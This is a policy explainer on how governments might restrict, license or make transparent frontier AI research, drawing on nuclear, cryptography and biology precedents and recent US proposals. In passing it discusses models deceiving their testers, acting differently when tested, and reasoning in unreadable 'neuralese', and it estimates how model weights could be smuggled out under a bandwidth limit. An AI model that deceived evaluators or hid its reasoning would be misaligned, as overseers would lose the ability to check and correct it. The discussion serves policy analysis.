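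When Scher and colleagues drafted the agreement, they judged that the AI systems of August 2025 did not obviously seem able to advance superintelligence much just by running, so inspectors could concentrate on the training of new ones. OpenAI announced its research intern about a year later. Under an agreement signed now, inspectors would probably also have to monitor the use of existing models, which Scher and colleagues acknowledge would be more invasive. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its recent papers warns that governments could lose workable options if they wait until models can automate research.

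### Would the monitoring invite repression?

A government could use many of these tools to control its scientists for other reasons. Scher's list includes software that records what researchers do on their work devices, intelligence gathering that extends to people close to them, and sting operations. He warns that without adequate safeguards, bad actors could use the mechanisms for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. Well-meaning officials could also do harm by applying the rules badly.

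Lie detector tests could put many innocent researchers under suspicion. Scher ranks them seventh of the eight measures against covert projects and accepts that scientists have not established that polygraphs are reliable for screening, but he suggests that a weak signal could be a reason to investigate further. If 20 of 20,000 researchers were breaking the rules, and a test caught 16 of them but wrongly flagged one innocent person in ten, it would flag about 2,000 innocent people. Fewer than 1% of all those flagged would be guilty.

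The proposals include safeguards. Automated reviewers would pass a case to a human only when necessary. A researcher's own government could oversee interviews by foreign officials, and inspectors would have to keep what they learned confidential. Scher and colleagues also recommend narrow legal powers, openness about how officials use them, and joint control by several countries.

These safeguards would protect researchers better from foreign inspectors than from their own government. Where courts are weak, a researcher might fear the home official who attends the interview. Asylum would help informants who managed to leave the country, but not a scientist whom the authorities falsely accused of restricted work.

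In response to the broader charge of authoritarianism, Scher and colleagues argue that inspections would be better than letting a company build a superintelligence that obeyed its makers, because perhaps one to ten people would then control the most powerful technology in existence. They add that the United States already conducts extensive surveillance and restricts the publication of nuclear research. The comparison is strong for readers who think superintelligence is close and that a ban would prevent it. Anyone who doubts either point would be accepting certain intrusion for a speculative benefit, and the existence of other surveillance would do little to reassure them. IFP is more cautious, and recommends that near-term policy avoid creating any regulatory apparatus that somebody is likely to misuse. Its proposals include whistleblower protections and public reporting on automated research,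 neither of which requires officials to monitor individual scientists.

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040 transparency plan* would make almost all code, experiments and training runs in frontier AI research public, while keeping model weights secure. Outsiders could then look for violations that a few overstretched auditors might miss, and companies and governments would find it harder to abuse their power. By the plan's very rough estimate, about 67% of algorithmic progress would leak, compared with 14% under its strictest form of secrecy. A government that wanted to slow research and keep it under scrutiny might accept that. The plan would suit a complete ban badly, because research would continue to produce new methods, and many of them would reach the covert projects that a ban is meant to stop.

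## What happened when governments restricted other fields of research?

No major government has yet banned a line of AI research, so the evidence on how a ban might work comes from other fields, mainly nuclear physics, cryptography and biology. Governments and scientists in those fields tried to restrict both ideas and things that are easier to count, such as plutonium, exported products and grants, with differing success.

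### Physicists who withheld their own papers

Physicists began nuclear secrecy before any government did. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York, feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb. In early 1939 he and a few friends asked laboratories outside the dictatorships to stop publishing on nuclear fission, as Weart recounts in *Scientists with a secret*. Under their plan, authors would still send papers to journals to establish who had made a discovery first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange the manuscripts privately.

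Several American laboratories and some leading British physicists agreed, but Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris refused. They doubted that everybody would comply, needed credit for their discoveries to raise money, and expected the manuscripts to reach Germany anyway. In April 1939 they published an estimate that each fission released three to four neutrons, which convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. Scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, and official research programmes followed. The group's refusal was enough to defeat the plan, even though only they and a group at Columbia University had been racing to detect these neutrons.

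The war made physicists more willing to keep fission research secret. In June 1940, as France fell, the physicist Gregory Breit persuaded American journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing them, and his committee held back the sensitive ones. His case grew stronger that month when two Berkeley physicists published the first step towards making plutonium because they had not realised it was relevant to fission. Breit's system had no legal force, but within weeks it covered all American work on fission.

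The most famous of the withheld results concerned graphite. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. In spring 1940 Enrico Fermi and Herbert Anderson at Columbia found that graphite absorbs very few. Fermi thought secrecy absurd but withheld the figure when a senior colleague asked him to. German physicists later measured a much higher absorption, gave up on graphite and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. Weart concluded that publication might conceivably have changed the course of the war, and Quist, in *Security Classification of Information*, takes a similar view.

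In *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024) recalculated the wartime measurements and concluded that Germany had not abandoned graphite by mistake, because the German graphite was unsuitable. Its impurities absorbed as many neutrons as 6.6 parts per million of boron would, compared with 1.4 to 3.4 parts for the American samples. German army reviewers recognised the problem in February 1942 but judged it practically impossible to make purer carbon. The Americans succeeded because they found exceptionally pure petroleum coke in Pennsylvania and gave graphite production the highest wartime priority.

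If Park and colleagues are right, the secret figure probably mattered much less than Weart thought. Werner Heisenberg had already predicted the same value from theory, and Germany's main graphite maker had lost its supply of American coke in January 1940, before Fermi made the measurement. Publication might have encouraged German physicists to look harder for pure carbon, but they would still have had to find some.

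### Nuclear secrecy by law

After the war Congress made nuclear secrecy permanent. The first draft of the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 would have left basic science free and restricted only "related technical information". According to Quist, legislators found that line too difficult to draw, so the final Act restricted all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, or using it to generate power. This information, known as Restricted Data, is "born classified", meaning that it is secret from the moment it exists, even if a private person with no government ties produces it.

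The rule has applied to weapon design for 80 years, but the strict version lasted only eight years for nuclear power, because companies wanted to build reactors. A new Act in 1954 let officials release information unless this posed an "undue risk", and from 1955 businesses could get permits to see secret data for civilian use. The government kept tighter control of civilian technology that was closely related to weapons. In the 1960s it asked four companies to stop their private research on gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium, and they complied. It has taken a private party to court to enforce the rule only once, in 1979, over a magazine article about the hydrogen bomb, and it dropped the case when someone else published much the same information.

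Secrecy did not stop the Soviet Union from testing an atomic bomb in 1949, after its spies had penetrated the American project. Other evidence suggests that a determined country could have built one without spies. In 1964 the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory asked a few young physicists to design a bomb using only public sources. Within three years they had designed one that would have been roughly as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, according to the National Security Archive (2025). The physicists were unusually able and had access to the laboratory's computers, but they had no experience with weapons.

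They also had no plutonium. The experiment's report estimated that a country would need a 200-megawatt reactor and processing plants to make 50 kilograms of it. These would cost about $60 million to build and would take several hundred staff and about $10 million a year to run. The National Security Archive still thinks design information deserves protection, but considers access to fissile material the greater barrier.

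Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, said in an interview with D'Agostino (2021) that access to written information was seldom the reason countries succeeded or failed in getting the bomb. He said politics, cost, treaties and sabotage explain more. His best argument for secrecy is that it might slow a country down and give diplomats more time, but in The National Interest's *Is Nuclear Secrecy Worth the Costs?* he doubts that it does even that very effectively. He also thinks secrecy did a lot of harm by discouraging the public from debating how many weapons their country should have and who could order their use.

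Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, take a more favourable view of secrecy. They note that only nine states have nuclear weapons and that there are no widely reported cases of a terrorist group having one, and they suggest that secrecy may have helped indirectly. Governments were also controlling fissile material over the same period, so that record can't show how much secrecy contributed. Some American officials wanted to rely on material controls from the beginning. *Liminal 1946* (2013), a post on a nuclear secrecy blog, describes a 1946 plan to put materials, instead of information, under international control. The Soviet Union rejected the version that Washington proposed, but the 1954 Act moved partly in the same direction. The United States began to help other countries build reactors, and relied on safeguards to stop them from diverting material to weapons. Nuclear weapons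 still spread only slowly after Washington had released much of what it knew about reactors, which suggests that material controls did more than secrecy to slow the spread.

### Cryptography, from munition to everyday product

Cryptography, the science of codes, doesn't depend on a scarce material like plutonium that governments can control. The American government listed it as a munition in 1954, so anyone who exported an encryption device needed a licence. This caused little trouble while few people outside government did research on codes. Then in 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published a way for two people to communicate secretly without first agreeing on a key. They had used no secret information, but the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, regarded their technique as classified, according to Stanford Magazine's *Keeping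 Secrets* (2014).

From 1977, US officials tried to restrict cryptography research with most of the methods that governments could now use on AI research. That year an NSA employee, apparently on his own initiative, warned the organisers of a conference that papers on cryptography might break arms export law. Martin Hellman of Stanford presented his students' work himself, because the university's lawyer thought a professor could better withstand a long court case, and nobody prosecuted him. The Patent Office used the Invention Secrecy Act to forbid George Davida, a professor in Wisconsin, to disclose an encryption device, and threatened him with two years in prison if he did. It withdrew the order in June 1978 after public protests (Mitchel Wallerstein, *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, 1982). The NSA's director, Bobby Ray Inman, sought a law modelled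 on the Atomic Energy Act, but neither Congress nor the Carter administration wanted one.

The NSA also reviewed grant applications to the National Science Foundation, which pays for much of America's academic research. It approved one from Ron Rivest, who used the money to help develop RSA, the system that came to secure most encrypted internet traffic. According to an internal NSA history, the proposal was worded so generally that nobody noticed the threat.

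Voluntary review worked better for a while. From the early 1980s researchers could send a paper to the NSA when they submitted it to a journal. By 1982 the agency had handled about 46 papers and objected to two, and it settled both cases amicably. Wallerstein warned that this would be hard to copy in other fields. Cryptography had only a few dozen researchers, most of whom worked together, and they published fewer than 100 papers a year. The NSA also understood the subject thoroughly. Even so, the system lasted only about a decade. Inman recalled that it "fell apart" because people had found so many new uses for cryptography.

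Controls on encryption products lasted longer. In the 1970s the NSA persuaded IBM to shorten the key in a national encryption standard from 64 bits to 56. Each bit doubles the number of keys an attacker may have to try, so removing eight made it 256 times easier to try them all. Export licensing meanwhile kept strong encryption out of many American products sold abroad. In the 1990s internet commerce made this expensive for American companies, and the researcher Daniel Bernstein challenged the rules in court. The government loosened them in stages. *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (Diffie and Landau, 2000) reports that industry saw the revised rules of January 2000 as a victory.

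The harm the NSA had feared came more slowly than it expected. Inman told Stanford Magazine that strong encryption systems became available but few people outside governments wanted them, so the agency could read more foreign traffic than it had projected. The export rules may have contributed to that delay. Inman later regretted his priorities. After the theft of designs for the F-35 fighter jet, he said he would now ask how quickly researchers could provide encryption to protect private companies.

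### Pauses in biology

Biologists have often restricted their own research before governments did. In 1974 a group of American scientists called for a voluntary pause on some experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. The following February, researchers at a conference at Asilomar in California agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter containment for more hazardous experiments. In 1976 the US government made these precautions a condition of its grants, and it relaxed them as the work proved safer than people had feared.

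The pause on recombinant DNA experiments was short, and scientists accepted it partly because it offered them a way to resume their work. It also could not stop anyone who chose to ignore it, and Soviet scientists did such experiments while it lasted. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning biological weapons, but it ran a secret biological weapons programme with tens of thousands of staff for about two decades afterwards.

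In December 2011, an American advisory board asked *Science* and *Nature* to leave details out of two papers on H5N1 bird flu so that others could not repeat the experiments. Two teams, in the Netherlands and Wisconsin, had altered the virus so that it could pass through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Nobody could work out a practical way to give the full papers only to researchers who needed them. The board changed its advice in March 2012 after seeing revised manuscripts, and both journals published the work that year. Flu researchers had agreed in January to stop such experiments for 60 days, but they extended the pause and it lasted about a year.

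In October 2014 the US government stopped funding "gain-of-function" experiments that might make the influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. Officials soon had to exempt some projects, because scientists also alter viruses to develop vaccines and treatments. In December 2017 the government replaced the pause with a special review for risky proposals.

In May 2025, President Trump signed an executive order suspending federal funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research until officials had written a stricter policy. Institutions that broke the rules could lose federal grants for up to five years. The order also required officials to propose controls on privately funded research, which grant conditions do not cover.

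### How AI differs

| | Nuclear weapons | Cryptography | Gain-of-function research | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial value | None for bombs, high for power | Low at first, then very high | Low | Very high already |
| Practitioners | Two leading groups on chain reactions in early 1939 | A few dozen academics around 1980 | A small number of laboratories | Thousands, perhaps tens of thousands |
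| Physical bottleneck | Plutonium or enriched uranium | None | Virus samples and secure laboratories | Advanced chips, though small experiments need few |
| Ease of copying | Easy for a design, hard for the skills and material | Very easy | Possible for a skilled laboratory | Very easy for papers and model weights |

Commercial demand did most to weaken the older restrictions. Reactor builders wanted nuclear data in the 1950s and internet companies wanted strong encryption in the 1990s, and both got most of what they wanted. The rules on bomb design survived, probably because no legitimate business needed the information. A government might also be able to suppress an AI technique that was useful only for harm. But a halt would most need to suppress methods that make training cheaper, which are very valuable to every AI company.

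The size of the field would also make AI research harder to restrict. Szilard's plan failed because of one laboratory, and the NSA's review system broke down as cryptography grew from a field of a few dozen people. Reviewers missed important work even when they had little to read. The Berkeley physicists did not see what their own paper revealed, and the NSA approved the grant that led to RSA. Officials reviewing AI research would have far more papers to judge.

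Mark and Scher compare chips to fissile material and algorithms to nuclear science. The analogy is useful because a government can count both chips and plutonium. But algorithmic progress keeps reducing the compute that a given AI capability requires, whereas a bomb needs a certain amount of plutonium however many papers physicists publish. Wellerstein's doubts about secrecy therefore apply only partly to AI, because nuclear secrets were of limited value as long as the material remained scarce whatever people knew.

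The fields also differ in how easily their results can be copied. Wellerstein observes that most technologies require practical skill as well as written information, but that the code of a computer virus is already the finished weapon. A trained model's weights are much more like the virus than a bomb design, because a thief with enough chips could run them immediately. A paper on a training method falls in between, because building a powerful model with it still takes skilled engineers and a large computer.

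The nuclear and cryptographic cases are also poor precedents for a halt, because American officials wanted to keep knowledge from rivals while their own scientists continued. The physicists' censorship of 1940 was followed by a crash programme to build the bomb. Only the biologists and their funders tried to stop the research itself. Their pauses lasted from several months to about three years, and the scientists involved mostly relied on public grants and expected to resume. An AI company that pays for its own experiments would have much less reason to wait.

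## What is lost when AI research is no longer open?

A rule that keeps methods from rival developers can also keep them from safety researchers, regulators and voters. Openness in AI takes at least four forms, and how much these groups lose depends on which forms the rule restricts.

| Form of openness | What it lets outsiders do | A rule that could close it |
|---|---|---|
| Published methods | Understand an idea, and reproduce it if they have the skill and compute | A ban on papers about new training methods |
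| Shared code | Run or adapt the work without rebuilding it | An export control on training software |
| Open weights | Run, inspect and modify a finished model without paying to train it | A licence for releasing weights |
| Disclosed safety findings | Learn how models fail and check what developers claim | A secrecy order on test results |

A rule can restrict one form of openness and leave the rest alone, but the forms affect each other. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) describes an early case. In February 2019 OpenAI announced its language model GPT-2 but held back the weights of the larger versions, fearing that people would use them to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Later that year two master's students at Brown University built and released their own version, partly to show that holding back the weights was futile. Few outsiders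 could afford to do the same with today's largest models. A ban on publishing methods would also leave a gap if developers could still release weights, because anybody who downloads them can see the model's architecture, though not how the developer trained it.

### Speed, competition and safety

In 2017, Google, Facebook and other leading developers regularly published their latest work. That year, the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* whether more openness, mainly the prompt release of code, algorithms and scientific ideas, would be good for the world. He expected it to help in the short term, because free ideas spread quickly and cost little to use.

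He thought openness would probably also speed up AI development, since researchers in different organisations would duplicate less work, and so leave the world less time to prepare. Safety research might also fall behind, because safety researchers tend to share their work anyway and would gain less from a general move to openness. But he considered the effect on speed fairly weak, and he was unsure whether openness imposed by law would speed development up or slow it down. A company that has to share its ideas earns less from them and may invest less in finding new ones. By the same reasoning, a government that imposes secrecy to slow AI down would stop ideas from spreading but preserve the profit in discovering them.

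Bostrom gave more weight to competition. If everybody has the same algorithms, developers differ mainly in their compute and data, so more of them stay close to the front. Suppose a safety mechanism takes six months to build and test after the rest of a system works, or makes the system run a hundred times slower. A developer with a long lead could accept either drawback. One with rivals close behind would lose its lead, and in a large enough field at least one team would probably go ahead without the safeguards. But close competition would also make it harder for a small group to monopolise the benefits of AI.

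Openness also lets outsiders look for dangers. Bostrom suggested that this might help safety research more than capability research, because developers get plenty of objective feedback on whether a system works but can more easily delude themselves about whether it is safe. Outsiders may also be more willing to work on safety, which benefits everyone, than on improving somebody else's product.

His verdict therefore depended on the kind of openness. Sharing safety techniques seemed "unambiguously good" if it did not reveal too much else. Openness about capabilities would help society prepare but might intensify a race. Sharing methods and code could be harmful shortly before very advanced AI arrived, but much less harmful if done long before, since the information would have spread anyway by the time the AI arrived. A project could start out open and become closed later, but nobody could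 then treat its early openness as a promise to share the eventual benefits.

The argument for late secrecy depends on the leading developer using its lead to be careful, which a ban on publication would not require.

### Does publication help attackers or defenders more?

Bostrom worried mostly about losing control of advanced AI and about who would hold power over it. Shevlane and Dafoe instead ask whether a publication helps people who want to misuse AI more than it helps those trying to stop them.

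A paper helps only those attackers in a "Goldilocks zone", who have the means to apply its knowledge but would not have found it anyway. Who falls in that zone depends on what researchers release. A new insight is most useful to highly skilled groups, code to less skilled ones, and model weights to anyone who cannot pay for a training run.

Defenders also benefit only from knowledge they lacked. Beyond that, somebody has to work on a remedy, an effective remedy has to exist, and it has to reach the people who need it at a reasonable cost. These conditions vary greatly between fields:

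- **Software flaws.** A vendor can often write a patch within weeks and send it out over the internet, so publication usually helps defenders once the vendor has had a warning.
- **Locks.** In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to replace the whole system, one building at a time.
- **Uranium enrichment.** A centrifuge blueprint helps a country to make a bomb but does not help its neighbour to build a better bunker.

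Shevlane and Dafoe think many misuses of AI are harder to defend against than software flaws, because AI can imitate people and so exploit ordinary social habits. For example, criminals have used an artificial voice to impersonate a company's chief executive on the telephone, relying on people's trust in a familiar voice, which nobody can patch. The defenders are also sometimes large technology companies, which might well have made the discovery themselves and so learn little from its publication. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research would reduce security in a significant fraction of cases.

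This argument for secrecy is incomplete because it leaves out the wider benefits of open science. It also applies better to a finished tool, such as a voice cloner, than to a general method. A fraudster can't directly use a technique that makes training 30% cheaper, and its effect on misuse depends on what other people build with it.

Scientists often defend publishing a risky paper by saying that somebody else would soon publish the same result. Shevlane and Dafoe reject this defence and tell researchers to ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. A government can act on that advice more easily than a single scientist can, because a law binds everyone in the country. But if laboratories abroad keep publishing, critics of the law can reasonably object that the same result would soon be published anyway.

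### How much do companies still publish?

AI companies have become more secretive, though no law requires it. According to *Research and Development*, part of an annual survey by Stanford University's AI institute, HAI, industry produced over 90% of notable models in 2025. Companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the training code, number of weights, dataset size or training time for several of the most resource-intensive systems.

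The Stanford researcher John Ioannidis and his team searched for papers from all 317 AI "unicorns", private companies valued at more than $1 billion, that existed between 1998 and 2025. They counted a paper if a company researcher was its first or corresponding author. More than half of the companies had none, according to *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文* (许, 2026), an article in a Chinese science newspaper. OpenAI has about 4,500 employees, but only eight had five or more qualifying papers. The count leaves out the blog posts and technical reports in which many companies now announce their results, so it understates how much they disclose.

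The companies have commercial reasons to withhold research. Nur Ahmed, an AI researcher at the University of Arkansas, told the newspaper that drug companies can publish a finding and still protect it with a patent, whereas AI companies often gain little from publishing. Google patented parts of the transformer, but nobody paid it for them, according to Mohamed Abdalla of the University of Alberta. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google still compete closely, however, so secrecy has not given any of them the comfortable lead that Bostrom thought would allow a company to be cautious.

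Companies still publish safety research, but they choose the subjects. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared safety and reliability papers from five leading companies and six American universities, and found that corporate research increasingly concentrates on the stages before a model's release. Outsiders may have to study more of the problems that appear in everyday use, and they lack the companies' records of that use.

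Some companies also want a say in what invited outsiders report. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish, to protect their trade secrets. Both had recently promised evaluators independence. *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) summarises their replies. Anthropic said evaluators it already knows decide for themselves what to publish, but it keeps a right to approve reports from new ones. OpenAI said it usually removes secret details, and evaluators may say when it has made large cuts.

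### What outsiders can study

Someone who can only send questions to a model sees only its answers. A researcher with the weights can also trace the calculations inside the network, retrain it, or remove its safety training to find out what a criminal could do with it. To learn why the model acquired some behaviour, a researcher may also need the training method and data, in order to change one thing and train the model again. Much academic work on the inner workings of language models therefore depends on open weights, and the open-weight models that companies release usually lag behind the best closed ones.

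Even evaluators with special access face tight limits. In Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice*, a METR staff member describes the group's recent study of whether AI companies might lose control of their models. METR had to explain in advance how each piece of information it wanted to publish was relevant to that risk. It could ask whether any model reasoned in "neuralese", internal signals that people can't read, instead of in English, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta all said that theirs did not. But METR could not simply ask the companies to describe their training in detail. For months, only a small group inside METR could discuss the answers, and once they could talk to more of their peers, they came across considerations they had not thought of.

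Outsiders may soon have no access to the strongest models. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, November 2026) reports that staff at both companies doubt whether some of their models can ever be released. If a company kept using such a model internally, outsiders could examine it only with the company's permission or under a law that required access.

### When safety research also raises capability

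A government could avoid much of this loss by closing only capability research, but capability and safety research overlap. Safety researchers often need capable models, because a weak model may not show the behaviour that worries them, such as deceiving its testers. Bostrom adds that some safeguards may depend on the details of a particular system, so nobody could finish them until most of that system exists.

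The results of safety research can also make AI more capable. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and training then rewards the kind they prefer. Safety researchers helped develop this technique to make AI do what people want, and it later made chatbots useful enough to sell to millions of customers. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040 transparency plan* mentions two areas where regulators would face the same trade-off. One is new architectures that learn from less data but are also easier to interpret. The other is scalable oversight, or ways for people to supervise AI on work too hard for them to check unaided. A company that can supervise such work can also train its models to do more of it.

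Safety findings sometimes help attackers directly. A team at the University of Washington built Grover, a model that writes fake news, and a detector for its articles. When the team used the detector to filter out the articles it recognised, the remaining articles were harder to detect. An attacker with the detector could do the same.

A publication rule could deal with part of the overlap by separating a finding from the method behind it. Researchers could report that a model deceives its testers, and give the evidence, without describing how the developer trained it. This would work well for test results but badly for new safety techniques, because other developers can't adopt a technique without being told how it works.

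### Can the public judge what it cannot see?

Secrecy also makes it harder to tell whether the restrictions are justified. If some research is permitted, officials have to decide which abilities are too dangerous, which algorithms to ban, and whether a company's safety case (its argument that a system is safe enough) is sound. The *AI 2040 transparency plan* warns that, if the research is secret, the only experts with up-to-date knowledge will work for the companies being regulated. Showing the research to rival companies would help, because they would readily report a competitor's recklessness, but they would still share an interest in weak industry-wide rules. If the research were public, academics could find mistakes in a safety case and courts could check whether regulators were acting fairly.

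Supporters of a halt to all frontier research can argue that the public would have less need for open research. If every new technique is forbidden, the public doesn't need to judge them one by one, and people whom the existing evidence has not persuaded may not be moved by more of it. The public can also learn a great deal from how models behave without knowing how to train them. This argument is fair for a short halt but weaker for a long one, because somebody must eventually decide whether to lift the ban, and in the meantime whether it covers a borderline project. If the evidence is secret, citizens have to take those decisions on trust. An American ban on publication would also have to overcome the legal protection of speech.

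### Proposals to require more publication

Some people who want to slow AI down would make companies publish more. *AI 2040*, a detailed scenario from the AI Futures Project, is meant as a recommendation, not a prediction. Axios reported its release in July in *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026). In the scenario, an agreement between the United States and China delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. One of the scenario's main principles is "total research transparency". Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project told the interviewers Rodriguez and Cox that AI projects should "basically publish everything about how they train AI models".

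Under Plan A, the two governments would limit the rate of algorithmic progress and ban "egregiously dangerous" lines of work. Séb Krier objected that a "cadre of elites" would decide which research to permit. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* replies that anyone could inspect the evidence behind a ban and check the regulators' work.

Companies would train models and run experiments in data centres separate from those that serve customers. The weights, some of the training data and a few other secrets would be stored in a database that no person could view directly. Code, prompts and the models' written reasoning would go into a second database, from which anybody could request material. Members of the public could also buy compute in these data centres and run experiments on unfinished models, with the same access as a company's own researchers.

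To stop anyone from smuggling out the weights, the plan would limit outgoing data to about one megabyte a second and copy all of it to a public record. At that rate, someone could still smuggle out a model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, in about twelve days if nothing else used the connection. The limit therefore protects the weights only if somebody also notices disguised data in the public record.

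The project expects publication to weaken the incentive to race. Many researchers would regret losing the ability to read a model's reasoning, but each company has a reason to explore neuralese, which would remove that ability, in case a rival does so first. If everyone could see such an attempt and copy any success, a company would gain little by trying it. Bostrom expected openness to make the race closer, but he did not assume an agreement restraining the competitors. Both could be right, since shared methods would give companies less reason to hurry while the agreement held. If it collapsed, many developers would have the same algorithms, and the race could be as close as he feared.

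The *AI 2040 transparency plan* also considers a "filtered" version, in which researchers and auditors work inside a secure site and release edited reports. By a very rough estimate, 47% of algorithmic progress would still leak because researchers would take ideas home with them, compared with 67% under total transparency. If those figures are about right, editing the reports would protect fewer secrets than one might expect. The project also concedes that companies might avoid safety research that could embarrass them if they could not hide the results.

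Leading AI companies and much of the US executive branch would probably oppose the plan. Some narrower proposals for pacing would require companies to publish only their safety work. A METR employee writing in Planned Obsolescence admires total transparency but notes that it would wipe out extremely valuable intellectual property and give up much of America's lead over China. The employee expects a more limited system that relies on outside auditors, some working inside the companies. Most methods would stay secret, so the public would depend on what the auditors were free to publish. Anthropic and OpenAI were negotiating over that freedom in October.

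## How could a government license the building of advanced models?

A licensing rule requires a developer to satisfy a regulator before it builds or releases a model, whereas liability law makes the developer liable for harm afterwards. Licensing mainly restricts applied research, because each application concerns a particular model. A government could require approval before training, before the developer uses the finished model in its own work, or before public release. Regulators of reactors, drugs and aircraft already require approval at comparable points.

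### What would a developer have to show?

Nuclear regulators step in earliest. Under the traditional American procedure, a company needs a construction permit before it builds a reactor and an operating licence before it runs one. An AI developer that applied before training could not submit test results, because the model would not exist yet. It could describe the size of the run, the data and the training method, predict the model's abilities from smaller versions, explain how it would protect the weights from theft, and promise to stop at set points for tests. The predictions would be the weak part of the application, because AI developers often discover what a model can do only by training it, whereas engineers can calculate a good deal about a reactor before it is built.

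Drug regulators face similar uncertainty and give permission in stages. Before an American company tests a new drug on people, it must send the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) results from laboratory and animal studies. The company may begin testing after 30 days unless the agency objects. Trials usually start with a few dozen volunteers and grow to hundreds or thousands. An AI regulator could similarly allow a larger training run only after the developer had tested the model from the previous run.

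The closest precedent for approving a model before internal use is in aviation. A manufacturer can fly a prototype under an experimental certificate, which forbids it to carry paying passengers and normally keeps it away from densely populated areas. An AI company might likewise get permission to test a new model on isolated computers, then have to show how it would monitor the model before letting it write company code or run experiments. Approval before internal use has become more important as companies use models to help build their successors, since a model could do harm or speed up the development of the next one without any customer seeing it. It is also the hardest kind of approval to enforce, because the same staff use the same model on the same computers whether they are testing it or working with it.

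Most product regulation applies at release. The FDA approves a drug if trials show that it is safe and effective for a stated use, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies an aircraft design that meets its airworthiness standards. By this stage an AI developer could present test results, reports from outsiders who had tried to make the model misbehave, and a safety case. Approval at release suits a government worried about misuse by customers, but it comes too late to prevent the theft of weights or an accident inside the company. For an open-weight model it is also the last chance to act, because nobody can recall the copies.

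Safety standards would be harder to set for advanced models than for the products of older industries. An airliner's structure must withstand one and a half times the greatest load expected in service, and a manufacturer can prove this by bending a wing until it breaks. Nobody has a comparable figure for a model that might deceive its testers. Drug regulation is a more encouraging example, since a regulator can approve a medicine without fully understanding how it works if trials show what it does to patients. But trials detect common side effects much better than very rare ones, and some AI models, unlike drugs, behave differently because they are being tested. An AI licensing authority would therefore have to rely at first on its officials' judgement more than on measurement.

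### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The most ambitious American proposal combines a licence with a permanent ban. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026 (S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House). According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the bill defines superintelligence as any system that either outperforms people at most kinds of mental work or could plan and bring about humanity's destruction or loss of power.

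The introduced bill covers a system that "exceeds" human ability, Cappelletti (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, so AI that only matched people would fall outside the main definition. Critics who say the ban would also cover such AI are right about the outline that the sponsors published a few weeks earlier. In that outline, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar proposed to cover any system that could "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that somebody could easily modify to do so.

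A machine that matched people at everything would probably still be illegal, because the bill also bans any system that shows even one of six "superintelligence precursor characteristics", according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an opinion piece in a libertarian magazine. One is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Others include hacking into computers, helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving people, and modifying the system's own functions. People can do AI research and deceive one another, so a machine that matched them would have at least two of these traits.

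The clause may even cover current models. As Reason points out, the sponsors claimed in their own press release that today's models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI". Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and he was enthusiastic about possible medical breakthroughs, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). But if a court read the list literally, a general-purpose chatbot used by a medical company might be illegal.

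The sponsors' outline contains no exemption for research. The ban on precursor traits forbids anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with one of the six traits, even internally, so it would apply to universities as well as companies. A theorist could still publish a new training method, because a paper is not an AI system, but an experiment that gave a small model one of the traits could be a crime. This would be a serious problem for safety research, because researchers sometimes deliberately train a model to deceive people so that they can study how to detect and remove the behavior. The law would forbid such experiments unless the new department found a way to permit them.

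The licensing part of the bill applies to "advanced" systems, which Stan reports are those trained with 10²⁵ operations or more. Suppose a company planned a run of 3 × 10²⁵ operations, which ten thousand H100s at full speed would finish in about five weeks. The company could not begin at first, because the bill would immediately pause work on such systems until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. It would then need a charter from the department, and would have to submit its plans before development and get final approval before public release. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* that the company would also have to give the head of the department complete access to its computer systems and buildings, including data centres. If the finished model had a precursor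 trait, the company could not lawfully keep it even for its own use. The sponsors' outline partly covers this case, since the department would supervise the removal of dangerous abilities.

The pause has no fixed end date. A president who disliked the law could prolong the pause by leaving the department short of staff, or make the licence meaningless by appointing officials who wrote weak rules. Congress could reduce that risk by setting deadlines for the department.

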